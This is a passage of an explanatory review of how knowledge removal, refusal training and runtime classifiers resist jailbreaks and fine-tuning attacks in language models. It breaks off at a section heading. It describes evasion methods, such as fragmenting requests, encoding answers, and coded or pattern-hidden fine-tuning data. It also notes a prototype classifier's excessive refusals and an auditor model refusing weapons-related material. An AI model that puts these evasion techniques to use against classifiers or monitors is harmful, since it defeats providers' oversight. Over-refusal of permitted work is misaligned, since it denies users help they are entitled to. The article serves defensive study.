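# Which attacks knowledge removal, refusal training and runtime classifiers each resist in language models

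## What each safeguard protects and what each attacker can reach

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. The documents include virology papers and security manuals, so the model can hold knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

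Developers rely on three kinds of safeguard to keep that knowledge from the wrong people. Knowledge removal aims to take it out of the model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights. A runtime classifier is a separate model, or a small probe on the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text), that checks exchanges during use and blocks the harmful ones. An attacker who can only type prompts faces all three safeguards, while one who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the classifier and attack the other two.

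### Filtering, unlearning and circuit breaking

Pretraining data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list 6,178 specialist terms from biology papers. Its stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second classifier, which judged their content and restored many of them. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. It either excluded unwanted tokens from the training signal or replaced them with a blank placeholder, so a single medical phrase didn't require dropping a whole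 article.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a method called CUT that has the typical two-part form. They feed the original model the prompt "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject, then the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference, h, is a direction that leads away from expertise. Further training then minimises

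L = E‖M_new(x_forget) − (M_old(x_forget) + c·h)‖² + α·E‖M_new(x_retain) − M_old(x_retain)‖²

where M_old and M_new are the activations of the original and the altered model at one chosen layer. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice, and the second holds the activations on ordinary text where they were. The constants c and α set the strength of each. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford took as their unlearning baseline, pushes the activations toward a random vector instead.

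Circuit breaking, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced, looks much like this from the outside. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, training adds small adapters at several layers of the network. The adapters must preserve the original activations on benign text and make them orthogonal to the originals on harmful text, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* also points out that a probe can detect when this happens and stop the output, which makes the method partly a runtime classifier.

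### Removal and suppression

Neither unlearning nor circuit breaking directly trains a model to delete knowledge. The CUT loss reaches its minimum once the activations at one layer match their targets. Li and colleagues found that updating only that layer and the two before it was enough, which leaves the weights in the rest of the network unchanged. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the more general point that the last stage of a model, which turns internal representations into words, can become insensitive to a fact that the representations still carry. Some methods called unlearning don't change the weights and instead edit the prompt or the activations during use. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, these methods may suppress the output while leaving the underlying representation intact.

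The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning outcomes from weakest to strongest. The weakest is behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. Next is a weakening of the model's internal representation of the material. The strongest is true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Filtering the training data reaches this level by construction, to the extent that the filter catches everything.

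It is hard to tell from outside where a given model sits on the scale. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of their unlearned models, found that the probes did only slightly better than chance, and concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. They concede, however, that it does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stronger test. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked it about others that nobody could guess from the first ones. If the model answers these correctly, the facts must still have been in its weights, because the fine-tuning could not have taught them. For knowledge learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. *Multilingual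 Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports partial recovery without retraining the unlearned model, by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

These results look to me like good evidence that unlearning, as practised so far, mostly suppresses.

Proving the opposite for any one model is harder. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note that the ideal reference, a model whose training data provably excluded the subject, costs too much for most researchers. Instead, they compared how models process Harry Potter with how the same models process authors invented for a benchmark, whom no model could have learned about. Their geometric measures separated the two cases in all ten models tested. After unlearning, the measures also correlated with how much an attacker could recover, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack. The filtered models of O'Brien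 and colleagues come close to the ideal reference, but the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000 in computing. Their blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents in tests, which falls short of provable exclusion.

### Three conditions for harmful help

As a simplification, a model gives harmful help only when three conditions hold together:

> harmful help = (knowledge in the weights OR knowledge in the context) AND compliance AND an unblocked exchange

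The context is the text given to the model during use: the prompt and any pasted documents or search results. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) treats knowledge in the context the same as knowledge in the weights, and the formula follows this approach.

An attack succeeds only if all three conditions are true, so a developer needs to keep only one of them false. Refusal training keeps the compliance condition false, and a runtime classifier keeps the last condition false. Knowledge removal is weaker because the first condition is met if the knowledge is in either the weights or the context, and removal controls only the weights. Circuit breaking doesn't fit the formula well, because it leaves knowledge in the weights but impairs the model's use of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that it can also impair the model's use of a passage in the context.

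The formula treats matters of degree as true or false. A model may know only part of a subject, comply with one request in ten, or have a classifier that misses some exchanges. The formula also treats knowledge as a list of facts that are either present or absent, and Shumailov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. If a developer deletes the concept of a tiger from a model that still knows what a cat is, and what "big" and "striped" mean, a user can define the tiger using those concepts, and the model can reason about it again. Deleting those concepts too would damage what the model knows about zebras.

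### Five kinds of access

A harmless case shows how the conditions work. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with the medicine filtered out. One of these models wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Suppose a developer has also trained such a model to refuse medical questions and placed a medical classifier in front of it, and someone wants to know what a bone cyst is.

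An attacker with prompt access only can send prompts and read the replies. A jailbreak can make the model comply, and a disguised question may get past the classifier, but a prompt that contains no medical information can't replace medical knowledge that was removed from the model. The model may cooperate, but its answer will be limited to what it still knows, such as facts about bacteria. Li and colleagues recommend unlearning because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks.

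Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer submit training data to a provider, which trains the model, keeps the weights and runs the result. Training on question-and-answer pairs from a medical textbook could restore removed knowledge and weaken refusals in the same job. The customer would still have to get past the provider's classifier to get an answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider also apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

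An attacker who downloads or steals the weights is outside the provider's control. They can train the model on medical papers for as long as data and computing power last, alter its activations directly, and run it without a classifier. The only remaining protection is tamper resistance, measured by how many steps or tokens of training it takes before the model correctly describes bone cysts. The difference between removal and suppression matters most here, because the attacker has to teach medicine to a model that never learned it but may only need to undo the suppression in a model that did.

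An attacker who supplies text in the context does not change the model. They might paste in a page from an orthopaedics textbook and ask for an explanation, and the model can answer from the page. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and stress that it works even when removal is perfect. Refusal training and the classifier remain in place, and the attacker must already have the page.

A model with search tools removes that last requirement, because it runs the query, finds the page and places the text in its own context. This changes the same term in the formula as when a user finds and pastes the page.

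| Access | Knowledge in the weights | Knowledge in the context | Compliance | Unblocked exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Out of reach | Not supplied | Attacker can change it | Attacker can try to evade the classifier |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Attacker can add it | Not supplied | Attacker can change it | Provider still runs the classifier |
| Possession of the weights | Attacker can add or recover it | Not supplied | Attacker can change it | No classifier unless the attacker runs one |
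| Text in the context | Out of reach | Attacker supplies it | Unchanged | Provider still runs the classifier |
| Model with search tools | Out of reach | Model retrieves it | Unchanged | Provider still runs the classifier |

Each row shows only what that kind of access adds. The last two rows assume a provider runs the model. Attackers can combine kinds of access, for instance by fine-tuning downloaded weights and then pasting a passage into the prompt.

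### Proxy knowledge and WMDP-Bio

Experiments on these safeguards rarely use real weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues did not build a public test from it because the test itself would help attackers. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Both teams measure proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful material that stands in for the hazardous kind.

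The most common proxy in this field is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark released by Li and colleagues. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and ways access to pathogens might widen. One question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary gene-therapy knowledge. The question writers looked for facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous ones, and experts removed anything sensitive. One version of the paper lists 1,520 biology questions, but the set O'Brien and colleagues used has 1,273.

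Li and colleagues tested whether the public benchmark questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They ran two models on both sets before and after unlearning with CUT, and accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models and one unlearning method. The benchmark also tests factual recall and leaves out most of what a weapon would require. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

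WMDP-Bio also has a known flaw, because models can answer some of its questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Their unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full set, only about seven points more. They also showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The unfiltered model scored 73.33% on those 405 questions and 43.20% on the remaining 868.

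O'Brien and colleagues call the 868 questions the robust subset. They also built a stricter version of 1,076 questions, in which the answer options are never shown together. The test computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts it for length, and selects the most probable one. A score on the full set is weak evidence of a model's knowledge, and a model that scores 40% on it may be using little more than surface features of the answers.

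## Prompt jailbreaks

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker who can only send prompts just needs to find a wording that overcomes the model's disposition to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" that a model learns on top of capabilities it keeps. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also trains "helpful-only" versions without refusal training, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one to write harmful answers as training material for a safeguard.

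Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests, but an attacker can phrase a request in any form the model understands, including encodings and low-resource languages, and can try again after every failure. Sharma and colleagues kept a set of chemical weapons jailbreak attempts out of their safeguard's training data. A model with only its own refusal training refused 14% of these attempts.

A single answer obtained through a jailbreak may be of little use. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need detailed, correct answers to most of the questions that come up in a weapons project, and would have no way of checking them. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a domain and in effect remove the model's safeguards. Most testing since then has also looked for universal jailbreaks, although some testers define "universal"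 more strictly than others.

### How hard current systems are to jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is close in accuracy to that from a similar model with no safeguards.

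Jailbreaking leading systems now takes more effort. The institute tested two of them, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute attributes such gains to additional layers of protection, including newer refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

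The gains are narrow, since developers defend biology more heavily than most other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the same institute, Davies (2025) put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not automatically more robust, either. When the institute plotted robustness against scores on a science benchmark, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

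Tests from 2026 show the same spread between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models. It split known jailbreaks into basic components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts across chemical, biological, cyber and other domains. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated the cost of finding one with the toolkit. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked across every domain and $24 for one that worked on cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

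The $14,000 figure is for a low-effort attacker who recombines familiar techniques. FAR.AI reports that for some models, human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated method, not included in FAR.AI's toolkit, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The figure is best read as evidence that casual attackers will fail against two of the four models, and is weak evidence of how a skilled team would do.

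### Building a classifier from a written policy

Much of the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours comes from safeguards separate from the model's own refusals. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and the first version is an example of how developers build such a system.

Sharma and colleagues start with a written policy, which they call a constitution. It lists categories of restricted content, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. The permitted list matters because a classifier that has learned only what to block will also block much ordinary chemistry.

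A helpful-only model then uses the policy to write training data, which consists of questions across the policy's categories with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards any refusals. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. It also prompts a model to invent new attacks and adds harmless exchanges written by contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the policy and generate new data, which is faster than collecting real examples of people asking about it.

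Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier is a language model that classifies the prompt. Its training examples include prompts meant to set up a coded way of communicating, since a coded answer could get past a classifier that checks only outputs.

The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect an answer to appear word by word and the system can't take back words it has already shown. At every token the classifier therefore estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

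L = λ·L_text + Σ L_label(y, p(harmful | first T′ tokens))

where the sum runs over every position T′ in the answer and y is the label of the whole answer. L_label penalises estimates that disagree with y. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which keeps the classifier a competent language model, and λ sets its weight.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to use one strategy to extract answers to all ten forbidden questions. A language model wrote a list of expected points for each question, and the grader counted how many of them an answer contained. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One reported attack appeared to succeed, but it exploited a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128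 tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. A safeguard can look strong by refusing everything, so some newer benchmarks also give credit for answering harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), for example, introduced an index that combines this credit with tests of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Sharma and colleagues' second version came closer to a usable balance. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one more refusal per 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

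### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

Later testing found this design vulnerable to two kinds of attack, because each classifier examines only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The first scatters a request through harmless-looking material, so that no part of the prompt appears dangerous. The second makes the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

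An exchange classifier can help catch jailbreaks that tell the model to disguise its answer with innocent-looking substitutions. It first judges the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt and all of the answer so far. A substitution is easier to recognise alongside the instruction that asked for it.

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack both designs, this time with eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own account. One attack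 on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

The number of vulnerabilities found per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. If both designs were equally weak and vulnerabilities were found in proportion to queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen about one time in four. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model.

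The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than its predecessor, so the next step was a cascade. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Only the larger classifier can refuse. The small one can therefore raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing and the user never notices. The cascade, newer models and a more efficient pipeline together reduced the computing needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

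Bounty hunters found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, but none of their attacks got answers to all eight questions. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the reason may therefore be the limits of its participants rather than the strength of the system.

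The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations the guarded model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training the probe raises a difficulty that comes from the labels. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to become harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, where the right score is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They average the probe's raw score over 16 consecutive tokens, giving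 z_t, and then weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens with low scores carry almost no weight, so the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless carries a great deal of weight, as it should when one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

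On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the two separate classifiers. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than pairing two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe monitors all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it. A weighted sum of both scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) then decides the escalated cases.

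Probes that use the guarded model's own activations may have a further advantage. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model can be easier to attack when its monitor is weaker, because the attacker and the model can communicate in a form the monitor can't interpret. A probe doesn't rely on a separate, weaker model to interpret the conversation, although none of these experiments isolates the effect of that difference.

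Cunningham and colleagues report the following for the four systems:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Bounty attacks that answered all eight questions | Running cost relative to older design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
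| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system revealed one high-risk vulnerability. In a month-long trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

It clearly uses less compute. Whether it is also more robust than the cascade is less certain, since a system exactly as weak as the cascade would have shown at most one vulnerability in that many queries about half the time. There is stronger evidence that examining prompt and answer together improves robustness. Together, the three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour only about one time in twenty. However, Anthropic changed the test for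 the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving attackers practice questions with the grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Attacks that evade a classifier can make the model worse at the attacker's task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, each of which split up the request and disguised the answer.

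Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack eliminated about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second eliminated about half.

The likely reason is that the model has to reconstruct the question, solve it, and write the solution in an unfamiliar form, which leaves less of its ability for the science than an ordinary question would. The model may also have to reason in that form, which it has had little practice doing because such text is rare in training data.

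This loss of accuracy matters most for novices, the people Sharma and colleagues worry about. An expert may notice the error in a garbled answer and ask again, but a novice will probably follow it. The bounty results don't fully capture the problem, because the grader counts expected points and an answer can contain many of them alongside serious mistakes. Some of the "high-risk" attacks may therefore be less useful than they look.

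But developers can't rely on jailbreaks to reduce a model's ability. The gap between 32.3% and 49% shows how much the loss depends on the attack, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that such methods exist, since its universal jailbreaks recovered accuracy close to that of an unguarded model. But some of the many systems it tested were weakly defended, and an attacker who faces no capable classifier doesn't need an elaborate disguise. It is not publicly known how much ability survives an attack on the strongest classifiers.

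Industry has begun to grade jailbreaks on this basis. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important of its four scores is capability gain, which measures how much the jailbroken model can do beyond what existing tools offer. The top score goes to a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable as one with no safeguards. A low capability gain score limits the overall rating, even if the jailbreak is easy to use.

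### Jailbreaking a model that lacks the knowledge

Refusal training and classifiers must detect a harmful request in every form it can take, so an attacker needs to find only one form they miss. Knowledge removal doesn't require detecting the request, because a model that complies still can't provide information it doesn't contain.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with two prompt attacks. The few-shot attack places 16 sample questions with correct answers before the real one. GCG-U searches automatically for a single string of text that raises the model's score across many questions. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, including a variant that adds latent adversarial training, which trains the model to suppress the subject while an adversary perturbs its activations. They ran each attack three times.

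Filtering did better than circuit breaking on average against GCG-U's optimised prompts. It did worse than circuit breaking against few-shot prompts, but still better than the unprotected model. Filtering looked strongest on the stricter version of WMDP-Bio, in which the model never sees the answer options together. Filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

Sixteen sample questions can't teach a model much virology, so the few-shot result may instead come from the model learning how to take the test. A filtered model still processes biology text normally, so it can pick up patterns in how the questions are written and use them to choose among the options. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing of such text, which would disrupt guessing as well as recall. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar effect in another of their attacks, which worked on multiple-choice questions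 but failed on the stricter version. If this is right, the filtered models' weakness to few-shot prompts is largely an artifact of the benchmark, and an attacker who needed a written explanation would gain little from such prompts.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking removed the models' weakness to few-shot prompts, and they performed about as well as before on the other tests.

The models in these experiments had no chat or refusal training, so the attacks skipped the step of overcoming refusals that a real jailbreak needs and only tried to draw out knowledge. This is a fair test of knowledge removal, which has to work even when refusals fail. The models were also small. A much larger model could know more of the surrounding biology and reason better from it, so it might fill some gaps that these models could not.

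### Safeguards on models deployed in 2026

Frontier developers now run classifiers routinely, and their designs resemble the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast first classifier that checks only whether an exchange concerns biology and a slower one that examines the exchanges that do. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content instead of a topic. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 is guarded against cyber misuse by the same pairing that Cunningham and colleagues tested, in which a probe screens the activations in all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a trained classifier.

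A developer may also have to draw fine distinctions between what it allows and what it blocks. NeuralTrust reports that the policy behind that system lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers need to do for their own software, but not in compiled programs, where the same work more often helps attackers. Vetted security professionals can apply to have the blocks lifted.

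A system can respond to a flagged exchange by switching models instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, takes over the conversation. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though of lower quality, which may let the developer set a more cautious threshold.

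Developers also plan for classifiers to fail. An Anthropic risk report lists real-time classifiers for its more heavily protected models alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. It also has a section on highly effective universal jailbreaks that have become public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also places blocking safeguards alongside monitoring and alignment. A provider that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak after discovering it, so how long an attack keeps working matters as well as how many hours it took to find.

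Developers disclose much less about data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but says it is unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

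The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives indirect evidence that Mythos 5 depends on refusals and classifiers for protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic judges that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work, though it falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. Whatever filtering went into the model, its weights retain enough ability to make a successful jailbreak useful to an attacker.

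## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

A customer who can fine-tune a model has less need for a jailbreak, because training can change how readily the model refuses. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer can attack only through a file of example prompts and replies. According to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the customer can't change the model's architecture, the loss function or the training procedure.

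To prevent misuse, the provider can therefore screen the file before training, test the model afterwards, and run classifiers on every later exchange. It also bears the whole responsibility for safety, as *Surgery* (2026) points out, since any harmful answers come from its own servers.

### Why a little training undoes refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the replies in the training file more probable. Refusal training works the same way, and an attacker's data only has to reverse its effect. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten examples of the right kind, along with harmless data, made a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide gives ten as the minimum number of examples its service accepts. A cap on file size would not help much, since the guide recommends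 that ordinary customers start with 50.

Fine-tuning data can interfere with a model's safeguards even if it looks harmless. Egler and colleagues note that this can happen with Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. This is probably because such data mostly shows a model doing what the user asks and seldom refusing. A customer with no bad intentions can therefore end up with a less safe model, and an attacker can pass for such a customer.

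Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *No, of Course I Can!* that existing fine-tuning attacks target only the first several tokens of a reply, so a provider can block them by having the original model write those tokens. They then built an attack that gets past this defence and succeeded in 57% of attempts against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty for it.

Before offering a model for fine-tuning, developers can try to make its safety training harder to undo. One method, Vaccine, perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that later training disturbs them less. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combined Vaccine with a method that limits how the weights respond to harmful training data, and tested the combination on Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The combination produced the safest content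 of the methods compared but did not score best on every measure.

### Screening the training data

A provider can run a moderation model over the training file and reject it if the examples are harmful. Openly harmful data is fairly easy to catch this way, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the main weakness of early attacks. Later attacks disguise the data. The survey includes one by Halawi and colleagues against GPT-4 that defeated four layers of defence: data screening, safety examples added to the training data, an evaluation of the finished model, and classifiers on its output.

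A better moderation model would help only up to a point. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) argues that even a very capable screener will miss some attacks if it judges examples one at a time. An attacker can put the information into a pattern across many examples, each of which is harmless text that the original model wrote. The same limit applies to a classifier that judges single replies during use. Attacks built on this principle worked against OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded a stronger monitor that had caught other fine-tuning attacks.

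However, the attacks obtained answers to multiple-choice questions. Picking one of four options conveys only two bits of information, whereas a page of written instructions contains thousands. The attacks don't show whether a hidden pattern could reliably carry that much. The argument also doesn't apply to a defence that examines the file as a whole and compares the model before and after training.

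### Auditing the trained model

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of content and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The category closest to weapons work is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. OpenAI also tells the customer which categories failed, which can help honest customers repair their data but gives attackers some guidance.

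A fixed test can miss a model that misbehaves only under conditions known to the customer who fine-tuned it, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Egler and colleagues measured how much this matters by having a language model audit fine-tuning jobs. When its only tool was a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, the auditor detected 19.4% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate.

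They propose an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, with a wider set of tools. It can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, write code, and question the original and fine-tuned models side by side. It can also adapt the harmful prompts to what it finds in the data. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider would block any job that scores above a chosen threshold.

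In one audit, the agent worked out from three training examples that the file was teaching the model a code. It then asked the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question in that code. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model answered the question. Neither a plain-text screener nor a fixed list of questions would have revealed that the fine-tuned model answered harmful questions in code.

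The evaluation used thirteen fine-tuned models. Eight were each produced by a different kind of attack, all of which passed basic content moderation, and five were benign. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 0% false positives | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
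| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by a further auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, is fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so 1% is a single false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, detection with all tools falls to 6.2%. Two of the simpler arrangements still reach 45.3% and 49.4%, and look like a safer basis for a real system. The five benign models are also too few to represent everything honest customers do.

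False positives matter because most customers are presumably honest. If one job in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 jobs an auditor with the headline rates (56% detection, 1% false positives) would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and flag 999 honest ones. At those rates, a flag is better used to prompt a closer look than to block a customer automatically.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. A strong enough auditor can also raise a false alarm by jailbreaking a model that nobody has tampered with.

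Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to an auditor like this one by using data it can't interpret or text that misleads it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Detection was lowest for an attack whose training data contained no readable hint of its purpose. A more capable auditor might do better, but the team used Sonnet 4 because the protections on the larger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with weapons-related or coded material.

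### Classifiers on the fine-tuned model's answers

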